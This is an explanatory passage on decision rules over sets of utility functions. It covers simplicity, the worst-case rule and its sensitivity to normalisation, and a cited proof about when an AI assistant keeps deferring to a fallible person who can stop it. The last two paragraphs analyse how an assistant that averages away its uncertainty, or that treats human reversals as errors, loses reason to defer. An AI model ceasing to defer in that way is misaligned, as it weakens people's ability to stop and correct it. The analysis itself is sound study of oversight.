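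The simplest good function is attractive when people need to read and check it. Rudin and colleagues point out that a large set of good models also lets users choose one that meets other requirements, such as fairness, without losing accuracy. But a function's simplicity is poor evidence that it captures the values of the person whose preferences it fits, since those values and their exact opposite can be almost equally simple to describe.

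A more cautious rule picks the option whose worst value across the set is highest. Chen and Liu describe preference robust optimisation, a field that applies this rule to investments and other risky decisions. The rule has a subtle weakness. Suppose the editor's assistant must choose between articles scoring (4, 1) and (2.5, 2).

| Normalisation | Lowest utility of (4, 1) | Lowest utility of (2.5, 2) | Cautious choice |
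|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | 2 | 2.17 | (2.5, 2) |
| Weight on accuracy set to 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | (4, 1) |

Both rows describe the same set of preferences. But the worst case compares utilities from different functions, and changing the normalisation can alter that comparison. So anyone who uses this rule needs a reason for the chosen scale, such as a common unit of money.

A system can avoid such comparisons by acting only when all the functions agree and otherwise asking the person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a related choice, in which an AI assistant can act at once, do nothing or defer to a person who can stop it. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the person sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will keep deferring only if it represents its uncertainty about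 the person's utility.

Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 5 or −1 to a person, and doing nothing is worth 0. The person knows which value is correct but makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 2.2, so the assistant should defer. But if the assistant replaces the two possible values with their average, it will treat the action as certainly worth 2. Deferring then appears to be worth only 1.8, because the person could only change the outcome by mistakenly stopping a good action. The average can be enough to choose an action, but it leaves out information the assistant needs to decide whether to ask first.

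Asking helps less when the person can't compare the options. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the assistant, since the person may pick at random and later reverse the choice. An assistant that treats those reversals as mistakes has less reason to defer to the person. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this confusion, and a set of utility functions can represent that answer if some of the functions rank one option higher and others rank the other higher.
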